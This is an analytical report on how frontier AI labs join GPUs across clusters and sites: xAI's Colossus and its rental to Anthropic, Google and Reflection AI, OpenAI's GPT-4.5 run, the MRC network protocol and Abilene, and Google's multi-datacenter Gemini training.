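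The "latency" at Colossus was probably time that data spent waiting in slow or congested equipment, or time lost resending dropped packets. Distance can't have been the main problem. Light covers 10 miles of fiber in about 80 microseconds, so a round trip takes 0.16 milliseconds. The round trip in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia took about 130 times as long, yet that run lost less than 4% of its speed.

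SpaceX expects its next models to have "multiple trillions" of parameters, which allows a rough estimate of the bandwidth the sites needed. With 3 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the gradient would be 48 terabits. Sending it at every step would take 4.8 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second, or one second over a link of 48 terabits per second. The faster link would need only 60 ports of 800 gigabits per second at each end. At the $10,000 per transceiver assumed for the 23-site network, its 120 transceivers would cost $1.2 million, which is negligible next to the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1 alone.

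The difficulty was more likely inside Colossus 1 or in the software than in the link between the sites, since SpaceX could easily have bought more bandwidth. Colossus 1's network was less than two years old when SpaceX gave up on the plan, so "aging" may just mean that xAI had designed it for the Hopper generation and for a single site. Replacing the network in a building full of working chips is a much bigger job than adding ports to a link. Microsoft, by contrast, planned its Fairwater sites around a private network from the start.

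### How slower chips hold up a step

Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, because xAI installed whatever it could get at the time. Epoch AI puts the number of GB200s at 30,000. Such a mix causes the "straggler" problem in synchronous training. If every group of chips gets an equal share of the batch, the fast groups finish early and wait for the last gradient, so the whole cluster runs at the speed of its slowest chips.

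The loss can be estimated from Epoch AI's figures, in which a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s and an H200 equals one. If every chip in the cluster gets an equal share of the work, each effectively performs like an H100. The table shows the result for April 2026, when Colossus 2 had about 220,000 Blackwell chips.

| Chips in the run | Effective power with equal shares | Effective power with shares matched to speed |
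|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 H100s | 276,000 H100s |
| Colossus 2 | 556,000 H100s | 556,000 H100s |
| Both | 450,000 H100s | 832,000 H100s |

If each chip had been given an equal share of the work, adding Colossus 1 to a run at Colossus 2 would have made the run slower, even over a perfect link. Within Colossus 1, the loss is smaller, about 17%, because most of its chips run at the same speed.

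Engineers can avoid much of this waste by running each copy of the model on one type of chip and giving the Blackwell copies 2.5 times as much text, so that all copies finish at about the same time. This takes extra software work because the chips also differ in memory and network speed. It also doesn't prevent unpredictable delays, such as those from a failed chip or a congested switch. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated at Meta, a run on 200,000 GPUs would have a failure every nine minutes, less than the 10 minutes they needed for a full restart. A run across all of Colossus 1 would have made almost no progress without software that lets the other copies continue when one fails.

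The benefit of solving these problems was also shrinking. In April 2026, joining Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 could have added at most 50% to the power of a training run. By June Colossus 2 had doubled in size, which cut the maximum gain to 25%, and by late November it was 19%. SpaceX could get more computing power for Grok by filling the new buildings than by repairing the connection to the old one.

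### Where the 11% figure comes from

xAI, which had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, had a model FLOP utilization of about 11% "in recent weeks," according to an internal company memo. Business Insider reported on the memo first. The Information then gave the figure, citing one person who had seen the data, in a report published no later than May 1, 2026, the date of a short summary called *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026). Many accounts of Colossus cite the figure as proof that the site didn't work. A researcher at a rival company called it appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%.

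Model FLOP utilization counts only useful arithmetic, so 11% does not mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. A chip that trains at 40% utilization for a quarter of the time, then waits while researchers study the results, averages 10%. The Information describes such stop-and-start use as common in AI development. The summary also mentions delays in synchronizing tens of thousands of GPUs, and reports that some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look better. It is unclear how the memo treated inference and rollouts, in which chips do less arithmetic because they spend much of their time reading from memory.

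Other outlets repeated the 11% figure but applied it to different sets of chips. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gave a higher chip count and compared the 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Tom's Hardware, drawing heavily on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, applied the figure to Colossus 1 alone and attributed it to that site's mixture of chips.

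The mix of chips within Colossus 1 could have reduced a utilization of 40% to about 33%, but not to 11%. The 11% was an average over all of xAI's GPUs, and fewer than half of them were at Colossus 1. In April 2026 Colossus 2 had two thirds of the computing power at the two sites. Even if Colossus 1 had done no useful work, an average of 11% would mean that Colossus 2 ran at only about 16%. So the newer site, which had uniform chips, was also far below 40%, partly because some of its chips had only just arrived.

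The figure is fairly well supported as a rough company-wide average over a few weeks, since two news organizations reported on the same memo, but it is poor evidence about any particular site or the network. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* notes that the figure could reflect a lack of demand, inefficient use of the chips, or both.

A shortage of people may also have mattered. Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Fortune (2026) reported that four of xAI's cofounders had left since the start of February. According to Huxiu, the pretraining team had fewer than five members by mid-May, down from more than 20 a year earlier. A team that small can't keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy with pretraining, even with a good network.

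### Who rents the chips, and for what

Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but saw revenue and usage grow at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to count usage at busy hours more heavily against its subscribers' limits. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. The uses it announced were all inference: raising limits on its coding tool, ending the busy-hour restrictions for many subscribers, and letting developers send more requests to its Claude models.

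Two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus said that its agreements with Anthropic cover capacity at Colossus II as well as Colossus (Willison, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either party can leave with 90 days' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, which means about 100,000 are outside Colossus 1. A commenter in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion of the prospectus, quotes an Anthropic cofounder as planning to scale up on GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June. If that is right, Anthropic may have taken over nearly all of the 110,000 GB200s in that site's first cluster.

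Musk has described the same arrangement as a 180-day lease, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Both descriptions can be true if the contract runs to 2029 but binds the companies for only about six months.

Google signed next, in June. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, with a lower rate before October 2026. Google's price per chip is more than twice Anthropic's. That would make sense if Google gets Blackwell chips, since most of Anthropic's are Hopper.

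The third tenant, Reflection AI, develops models whose parameters anyone can download. It pays $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion in all (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026). Reflection said it would use Colossus 2 to train and improve its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*427亿！马斯克拿下AI算力大单*, 2026).

| Tenant | What it rents | Price per month | Term | Announced use |
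|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | Serving Claude |
| Google | about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | Not part of the reported terms |
| Reflection AI | GB300s at Colossus 2 | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | Training open models |

All three contracts allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice, in Reflection's case after the first three months.

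At least one tenant therefore rents chips for training. At Google's price per chip, Reflection's $150 million would rent about 18,000 GPUs, which is plenty for a serious pretraining run but only a small part of the site. A run of that size would not need a network that joins hundreds of thousands of chips. Anthropic has announced only inference at the site, although it may do other work there too. Even if it doesn't, each chip that serves Claude in Memphis can free another elsewhere for training.

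SpaceX also kept part of Colossus 2 for itself. It said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there, and in September 2026 Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* still described Colossus 2 as the place where the company trains Grok. A statement in a prospectus deserves more weight than a social media post because a company can be liable for misleading investors. But the statement doesn't show how many of the chips were used to train Grok 5 or whether they formed a single cluster.

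A rough count suggests that SpaceX still had enough chips to pretrain a very large model after renting some out. If the Google and Reflection contracts are for Blackwell chips in Memphis, and Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is also Blackwells, then the three tenants had the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s in late November 2026. That leaves about 900,000 for SpaceX, more than three times the computing power of Colossus 1.

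### Failed training site, flexible asset or marketing?

There is strong evidence that xAI built Colossus 1 for pretraining and then fell short of its plans. The company called it a training cluster, used it for its own models for about 20 months before any known outside company rented it, and planned to include it in a larger cluster. Tom's Hardware, citing Mirae, reports that xAI had moved its core training work to Colossus 2 by May 2026, which implies that it had been training at Colossus 1 before. The technical problems explain why SpaceX gave up the old site and kept training at the new one, but not why it also rented out part of Colossus 2, whose chips were new and uniform. A shortage of staff, weak demand for Grok and the very high prices other companies were offering better explain that decision.

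xAI could instead have planned Colossus as a flexible asset from the beginning. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that SpaceX can rent the chips to customers, train Grok on them or use them for its satellite internet service, Starlink. It can also end a rental with 90 days' notice. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Musk tends to invest in more infrastructure than his products need, and that Colossus 1 had capacity Grok's users never needed. This explains how SpaceX could hand a whole site to a competitor within weeks. But any large site full of GPUs is flexible in this way, whatever its builder intended. If xAI had planned in 2024 to rent out the site, it would probably have looked for tenants before 2026, since idle chips lose value quickly.

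The word "coherent" was at least partly marketing. In its prospectus, SpaceX claims to have been first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The glossary defines "gigawatt" but not "coherent", and it defines a training cluster as a system for "training and running" AI models, so a site that only served chatbots would qualify. The 1.0 gigawatt that SpaceX reported at the end of March 2026 was the combined total for Colossus 1 and Colossus II. The first two clusters at Colossus II came to only 430 megawatts, and the next phase was not yet fully operational when SpaceX filed the prospectus on June 1. A coherent gigawatt would have required a fast connection between the two sites, which SpaceX's engineers failed to get working, according to Ludlow's sources.

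The claim became more plausible a few weeks later, in mid-June, when Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone reached 946 megawatts, nearly a gigawatt. By then, however, Anthropic was probably using part of the site, and it is still unknown whether the rest worked as a single cluster. "Coherent" described Colossus 1 better in early 2025, when xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 of its 200,000 GPUs.

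These explanations can all be partly true, because they concern different times and different buildings. xAI chose the design of Colossus 1 in 2024. SpaceX decided to rent it out in 2026, after it had built a better site, lost much of its pretraining team and started preparing to go public. Alderson attributes the rental to a wish to improve SpaceX's finances before the listing, a real shortage of chips elsewhere and SpaceX's speed at building data centers. According to Axios, renting out Colossus 1 also let SpaceX avoid writing off billions of dollars of unused capacity before the listing.

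Mirae's analysts estimated that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, nearly half of what Epoch AI thinks it cost to build. A company that had built the site purely for pretraining would have been about as likely to accept that much money as one that had always meant to rent it out, so the rental is very weak evidence of what the site was built for. Renting it out in the autumn of 2024, when xAI had no second site and was trying to catch up with its rivals, would have been much stronger evidence against a pretraining plan.

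Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November 2026, more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Musk had warned his engineers that he would fire people for wasting GPUs, and suggested that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI. He has also kept the option of taking back the chips he rents to Anthropic: "If compute gets super tight, I said we might need it back at some ..."

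## OpenAI: GPT-4.5 on several clusters, then Abilene on one network

SpaceX gave up its plan to train across three campuses, according to Bloomberg's sources. OpenAI had already pretrained a frontier model on several clusters in 2024 because no single cluster had enough chips. It also spent about two years working with chip and network companies on a design to make more than 100,000 GPUs work reliably as one cluster. The companies published the design along with records of failures during real pretraining runs, so this case requires much less guesswork than Colossus.

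### GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any one cluster had

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a recorded discussion among people who worked on the project that the run needed more computing power than any one cluster could supply. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said, in a passage transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the recording. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives the training hardware as "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", but the plural is weaker evidence, since a company can pretrain a model on one supercomputer and carry out later stages on another.

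The clusters may or may not have been far apart. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It based its chip count on Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. Tootoonchian's description would fit either several clusters at Goodyear or Goodyear combined with sites elsewhere. GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could pretrain across separate network fabrics, but not that it could do so over long distances.

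Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of the same recording, quotes participants as saying the project took about two years, hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Preparation began a year before training and included several large test runs. Six to nine months before the launch, researchers and systems engineers began designing the model and its infrastructure together. Even so, they started the run with problems unsolved, and hardware failed often in the early months.

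One bug crashed the job only once every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers traced it to the summation function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, in a code path that few other users trigger. Fixing it also resolved several faults that had seemed unrelated.

Most of this trouble could have happened on a single cluster of the same size. Tootoonchian linked one change in particular to the move to several clusters. It was in "state management", which broadly means how the software tracks the model's parameters and the run's progress. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4 software unchanged, and the team could barely keep even the revised software running.

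For a run ten times larger, Tootoonchian most wanted fault tolerance, with the network working around its own faults so that the people running the job would not have to worry about them. In September 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis had judged OpenAI's and Microsoft's long-term infrastructure plans much more aggressive than Google's. Building on that scale would make such faults far more common.

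### Why a large job amplifies small failures

In May 2026 OpenAI published Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol it developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA for moving data between GPUs. Tootoonchian co-wrote the accompanying paper.

A small calculation shows why it is needed. Suppose that each GPU's network connection delivers its data late in one training step out of 100,000. A job on 8 GPUs would then have a late delivery in about one step out of 12,500. A job on 100,000 GPUs would have at least one in about 63% of its steps, because the chance that all 100,000 connections are on time is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. The connections are equally reliable in both jobs, but the larger job has so many that at least one is late in most steps, and the other GPUs have to wait for it.

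Two OpenAI engineers, Mark Handley and Greg Steinbrecher, compare pretraining traffic with ordinary internet traffic in *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), an episode of the company's podcast. On the internet, many independent conversations share each link, and the more there are, the more evenly the load spreads. In pretraining, the GPUs all send at about the same time, so the engineers have to design for the most crowded link rather than the average.

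Outright failures become more frequent too. If they are independent, doubling the size of a cluster halves the average time between them. Networks make this worse because they have tens or even hundreds of components for every GPU, by Steinbrecher's count. The connection from one GPU to its first switch may contain eight lasers, and a single building can have millions of optical links.

Before MRC, a single failed link between a GPU's network interface and its first switch would crash the whole job, and OpenAI had to restart it from a checkpoint. Failures deeper in the network could also crash the job, or stall it for seconds or tens of seconds while the switches exchanged updates and computed new routes.

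### Eight parallel networks in place of one

In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain how they reduced the number of parts. They start with GPUs that can each send 800 gigabits per second and switches with 64 ports of that speed. For every GPU to send to any other at full speed, each switch in the lowest tier must use half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the tier above. Three tiers of these switches can connect 65,536 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, a builder would have to add a fourth tier, accept less bandwidth between tiers, or build several separate networks.

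They instead split each interface into eight ports of 100 gigabits per second and connect each port to a different switch. The same switches now have 512 slower ports, which they use to build eight parallel networks called planes:

1. In each plane, a switch in the lower tier connects to 256 GPUs and to 256 switches in the upper tier.
2. Each switch in the upper tier uses its 512 ports to connect to 512 switches in the lower tier.
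3. The plane therefore joins 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs.
4. Each GPU has one port on every plane, so it can still send 800 gigabits per second in total.

Two tiers of switches with *p* ports each can connect up to *p*²/2 GPUs. Splitting each port into eight multiplies *p* by 8 and the maximum number of GPUs by 64.

| | One 800-gigabit network | Eight 100-gigabit planes |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 64 | 512 |
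| Tiers of switches | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum number of GPUs | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches on the longest path | 5 | 3 |
| GPUs within reach of one switch | 32 | 256 |
| Capacity lost when one link between switches fails | 3% | 0.4% |

For the same number of GPUs, the two-tier network needs three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many optical parts. It therefore costs less, uses less power, and has fewer parts that can break.

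The design supports at most 131,072 GPUs, and the largest job that Araujo and colleagues report used about 75,000. OpenAI and Microsoft have also built supercomputers with four planes of 200 gigabits per second. By the same formula, four planes can join only 32,768 GPUs at full speed with two tiers. One four-plane cluster nevertheless ran a 50,000-GPU job, so it presumably had less bandwidth between tiers or several such networks side by side.

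### Hundreds of paths, chosen by the sender

Traditionally, each transfer follows a single path so that its packets arrive in order. With that method, adding planes would make congestion worse. Each transfer could use only one plane, which has an eighth of its GPU's bandwidth, and two transfers might still collide on the same link. Steinbrecher compares this to throwing the same number of balls into more bins, which makes the fullest bin fuller relative to the average.

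MRC instead spreads the packets of each transfer over many paths, usually 128 to 256, divided equally among the planes. Each packet carries the memory address for its contents, so the receiver can store packets in whatever order they arrive. If a switch on one path becomes congested, it marks the packets, and the sender avoids that path for a while. If a packet is lost, the sender resends it on another path and stops using the suspect path until test packets get through.

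Packets can also be lost on a healthy path when too many GPUs send to one destination at once. The switch then removes a packet's contents and forwards only its header, so the receiver can request the missing contents immediately. The header also signals to the sender that the destination was busy, so the sender doesn't drop a working path.

OpenAI also had senders choose the route instead of switches. In most data centers, switches calculate routes and revise them after a failure. OpenAI turned this off, and each sender now writes the full list of switches on the route into the packet's destination address. Each switch finds its own identifier in the address, removes it, and forwards the packet to the next switch on the list, using a table that engineers fill in at installation and almost never change.

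This deliberately makes the network less flexible. MRC can abandon a broken path within tens of microseconds, long before ordinary switches would finish updating their routes. Those later updates would only disrupt traffic that MRC had already rerouted. Fixed routes also let engineers see exactly which path a lost packet took. OpenAI uses test packets to check every link in the network every millisecond, whether or not a job is running.

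Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with the usual protocol, RoCE, on 64 AMD GPUs. In the ring exchange that combines gradients, RoCE with a single connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible throughput. RoCE did better with 16 connections, but MRC with one connection outperformed it. When the researchers made the network drop 0.1% of packets, MRC barely slowed down for large messages. At 1% loss, it reached only about a third of the intended throughput. They had no large cluster for a direct comparison, so the size of MRC's advantage at 100,000 GPUs is uncertain.

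### What happened during real pretraining runs

The production records cover jobs about a thousand times larger. OpenAI's engineers saw several links a minute between the two tiers of switches drop out and come back, with no measurable effect on synchronous pretraining. They stopped treating such links as urgent, and technicians now repair them while the links remain in service.

This also lets training begin before a site is complete. Steinbrecher describes technicians installing fiber for one hall while GPUs in another were already training. Their work repeatedly knocked out links, more often than normal wear would, but the researchers did not notice. MRC works without advance information about which links are broken. In the first minute of a 75,000-GPU pretraining job, each connection lost fewer than five packets as it found working paths. OpenAI has to start such large jobs gradually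 anyway, to avoid destabilizing the power grid.

OpenAI also rebooted four upper-tier switches while training a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The accompanying paper describes four such reboots during a 75,000-GPU pretraining job, almost certainly the same run. In one case, a switch stayed on but stopped forwarding packets, and an automatic system restarted it. About a quarter of the job's connections used that switch, and together they lost about 580,000 packets. Throughput dipped briefly when the switch failed and recovered once the senders stopped using that path. The reboot itself had no effect, and the network engineers didn't need to coordinate it with the people running the job.

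Links between GPUs and their first switches are more important, because each GPU has only four or eight of them. During a 50,000-GPU pretraining job, an optical component at one switch glitched and interrupted four links, three of them to servers in the job. The whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute, then returned to full speed. The slowdown lost the equivalent of about 210 GPU-hours. A restart that took 10 minutes, as it did for Salpekar and colleagues at Meta, would have lost 8,300.

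MRC doesn't prevent every crash. If the optical component at the GPU's end fails, the GPU loses all its ports at once and its connections break. Araujo and colleagues have seen this happen, though rarely. They work for OpenAI, Microsoft and three companies that sell chips for such networks, so they have reasons to present MRC favorably. But they published the slowdowns and the remaining weak points, and they name the type of job each time.

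### Why inference would not justify the network

A company that only served models would get little from joining 100,000 GPUs this tightly. If it ran each copy of a model on 72 GPUs, it would have nearly 1,400 copies. A failed connection might disable one copy, or 0.07% of the company's capacity, and software could send that copy's requests to the others. In synchronous pretraining, the same failure could stop all 100,000 GPUs. Separate prefill and decode machines need fast connections, but each group has to reach only some of the others, so many small networks would be enough.

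Full bandwidth across more than 100,000 GPUs is therefore a fairly strong sign that the builder wants very large synchronous jobs. Using MRC is a weaker sign. OpenAI released the specification for anyone to use, and a companion paper, *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), describes the protocol as an incremental extension that builds on existing hardware designs. As more equipment supports MRC, companies may use it simply because it is reliable and needs fewer switches.

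Araujo and colleagues also want full bandwidth because it makes jobs easier to place, which is useful in any cluster that many people share. OpenAI reports that jobs on one cluster do not slow each other down, and Steinbrecher adds that researchers no longer have to worry about sharing a rack with someone else's job. The network therefore also suits hundreds of separate experiments, or reinforcement learning with rollouts on some GPUs and model updates on others. A research company might build it even if it had no plans to run a single job across all the chips.

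OpenAI's engineers describe synchronous pretraining as the workload that made MRC necessary, and they document two such jobs, with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. This is direct evidence that OpenAI's network as a whole is used for pretraining, so we don't have to infer the use from the design. The evidence is less direct for any particular site because the paper identifies the clusters only by letter.

### What has run at Abilene

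Abilene, in Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each of the eight buildings holds about 50,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). All the GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whereas Colossus 1 has a mixture of generations. The dates and power figures below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

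| Date | Buildings in operation | Approximate number of GPUs | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 50,000 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 200,000 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 300,000 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 400,000 | 824 MW |

Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings. Estimates of how many were running are less certain. In mid-April, Epoch AI thought four were, but days later Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, the capacity of only two buildings.

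OpenAI has named one model that it trained at the site, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* states that the model "was trained" in Abilene on GB200 systems. GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026, so OpenAI probably had no more than two buildings, or about 100,000 GPUs, to train it. One two-tier MRC network could connect that many GPUs.

"Trained" can refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Some outside observers think OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 elsewhere and used Abilene for reinforcement learning. Pretraining at Abilene is likely, but the network evidence doesn't prove it. OpenAI uses MRC at Abilene and has pretrained frontier models on MRC networks, but it also uses MRC in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, so the 75,000-GPU run could have taken place there. If that run was at Abilene, it must have spanned at least two buildings.

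Abilene's chips can also serve models. NVIDIA says that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was "trained and served entirely" on the type of rack installed at Abilene. It also says that GPT-5.5 runs on this type of rack when answering requests in Codex. These accounts show that OpenAI can switch such racks between training and inference, but NVIDIA doesn't name the sites, so it is unclear how much of each OpenAI does at Abilene.

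The campus is also now too large for the two-tier design. It has about 400,000 GPUs, three times the design's maximum of 131,072, so a single job on all of them would need a third tier of switches or links between several networks. Araujo and colleagues say they use an extension of their routing scheme to send data between clusters. OpenAI could therefore combine several clusters again, as it did for GPT-4.5, but with hardware it designed for the purpose.

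OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900-megawatt site. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't need the largest possible cluster in one place for its next pretraining run, since price, financing or timing could also explain the decision. Another Stargate campus, with about 2 gigawatts planned, is under construction just across the county line, close enough to connect to Abilene with little fiber.

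OpenAI may not expect its largest future runs to keep every chip in sync. Participants in the discussion of GPT-4.5 considered whether anyone would ever pretrain a model synchronously on 10 million GPUs. One expected a training run of that size, but another thought it would be only "semi-synchronous".

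## Google: Gemini trained across several data centers

By the end of 2023, Google had spread a frontier pretraining run over several data centers for the first version of its Gemini models. OpenAI did the same across several clusters in 2024 to pretrain GPT-4.5. Google used its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and a network it had built over many years for its other services. Google's pretraining plans are hard to infer from its buildings because it had fast links between sites before Gemini existed and did not need one giant site.

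### The first Gemini: copies in pods, gradients between them

The first Gemini came in three sizes, of which Ultra was the largest. Google's Gemini team describes its training in *Gemini* (2023). Ultra ran on a "large fleet" of TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers, in groups of 4,096 chips called superpods. The work was divided as follows:

1. Inside a superpod, the chips form cubes of 64. Optical switches join the cubes into a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, and can rearrange them in about 10 seconds.
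2. Each superpod held at least one complete copy of the model, split across its chips. The heaviest traffic therefore stayed on short, fast links between neighboring chips.
3. Each superpod worked on its own share of the batch. The superpods then combined their gradients over Google's ordinary data center networks, including the links between data centers.
4. The software scheduled these exchanges to overlap with computation as much as possible, so the length of a step varied very little.

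The Gemini team judged the network's delay and bandwidth "sufficient to support the commonly used synchronous training paradigm". The papers the team cites on that network date from 2018 to 2023, so at least part of it was in service years before Gemini.

Having many copies of the model also helped Google recover from failures. It kept spare copies of the model's state in memory, so a group that failed could recover from an intact copy. The usual method is to save the run's progress to storage periodically and reload it after a crash. Google's approach raised the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97% in its largest job. Google also left a few cubes in each superpod idle as spares.

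Another problem was silent data corruption, in which a chip makes an arithmetic error without reporting it. In synchronous training, such an error can spread to every copy of the model through the combined gradient. The Gemini team expected this to affect the run every week or two. The team's software could repeat any computation exactly, so engineers could compare the results and find the faulty machine.

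Google did not name the sites or give the number of superpods. "Multiple data centers" could mean neighboring buildings or distant cities, but it most likely means campuses in the same region. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes Google software called MegaScaler that splits a synchronous run across several pods on a campus and across several campuses in a region.

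Google uses the same arrangement for much smaller models. *Gemma* (2024) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that Google trained on 16 pods of 256 chips. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, and the gradients were combined over the data center network. The total of 4,096 chips is the same as in a single superpod of the kind used for Ultra. Joining pods over a network is thus routine at Google and does not by itself indicate a frontier model.

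### Gemini 2.5 and its successors

For Gemini 2.5, Google moved to TPUv5p chips in pods of 8,960. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that training again used synchronous data parallelism over multiple pods in multiple data centers. Even two pods would total 17,920 chips.

Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour. In earlier runs, each interruption could delay training by 10 minutes or more while the job waited for healthy machines. The new software drops the group of chips that contains the fault and, after a pause of tens of seconds, continues with the rest at about 97% of full speed.

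Google's figures give a rough idea of how much time this saved. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and about half of the remaining time, or two minutes in every hour, went to regrouping them after failures. Four 30-second interruptions an hour would account for those two minutes. If each had lasted 10 minutes, they would have taken up 40 minutes of every hour.

The other half of the lost time came from rare cases in which regrouping failed. Google doesn't list waiting for data from other sites as a separate loss, so either the exchanges overlapped with computation or Google counted the waits as computing time. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much the long links slowed training, but we can tell that a multi-site run could keep going despite frequent failures.

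Google also became faster at catching silent data corruption, finding the faulty chip in minutes instead of hours. The software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results, about 0.25% of all steps. Only 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one in 6,700 steps overall.

There is less evidence about later models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software. Pathways lets one program direct all the chips in a run, and Google used it for the earlier multi-site runs. But Google also used it for the small Gemma models, so its use for Gemini 3 is consistent with training at several sites but doesn't prove it.

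In July 2026 Google called Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Google had finished a version, Gemini 4 Argon, by October, when it updated the model's entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google needed several data centers for its largest run in 2023 and probably needed several again, but this is a guess from past practice that the word "ambitious" does not confirm.

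### Campuses 15 miles apart

Google's data centers are unusually well placed for training a model across multiple sites. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues mapped two regions where Google had several large campuses close together.

| Region | Campuses | Power, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa and Nebraska | Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, about 15 miles from one another; Lincoln, about 50 miles away | Over 500 MW at Council Bluffs and Papillion in 2023; about 1 GW forecast for all four by 2026 |
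| Columbus, Ohio | Three campuses, including New Albany | 1 GW forecast by the end of 2025 |

Some of this power was for traditional computing rather than AI. Patel and colleagues say traditional computing used significant capacity at Council Bluffs, and they could only infer which building there held most of the TPUs. New Albany already housed three generations of TPUs.

Signal delay is not an obstacle at these distances. Even the two regions are only about 1,100 km apart in a straight line, similar to the distance between the Chicago and Virginia sites in NVIDIA's test.

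The main advantage of neighboring campuses is that high bandwidth is easier to install. For distances under about 50 km, a company can plug long-reach transceivers straight into its data center switches. Up to 64 transceivers can share one pair of fibers, which then carries 25.5 terabits per second. Longer routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km and several other kinds of telecom equipment.

Patel and colleagues thought that AI companies could soon reach 5 petabits per second between campuses in one region and 1 petabit per second between regions. In their example, a model has 100 trillion parameters stored at 32 bits each, and sending all of them would take 0.64 seconds within a region and 3.2 seconds between regions.

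A link of 5 petabits per second needs about 200 fiber pairs and 12,500 transceivers at each end. Companies usually lay hundreds or thousands of pairs when they dig a trench in a metropolitan area, so a builder could have enough fiber to train synchronously across nearby campuses without having planned to.

The campuses don't have to be the same size. As with chips of different speeds, the software can give a smaller campus less of the batch and then weight its gradient proportionally less.

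According to Bloomberg's sources, SpaceX gave up on joining Colossus 1 to sites just over 10 miles away. If Google trained Gemini across its Iowa and Nebraska campuses, it succeeded over a greater distance, with a network and software it had been developing for years. In that case, the distance between sites is not enough to judge how hard it is to join them.

### The 2026 network: one fabric for training, a shared one between sites

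Google distributes AI work among campuses to exceed the power limits of any one site, according to *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026). Koley and Singh write that moving power is far harder than moving data over fiber, so Google puts data centers where it can get power.

In April 2026 Google announced a new network fabric for this work, called Virgo. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, divide the whole network into three parts:

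- Very fast links join the chips inside each pod.
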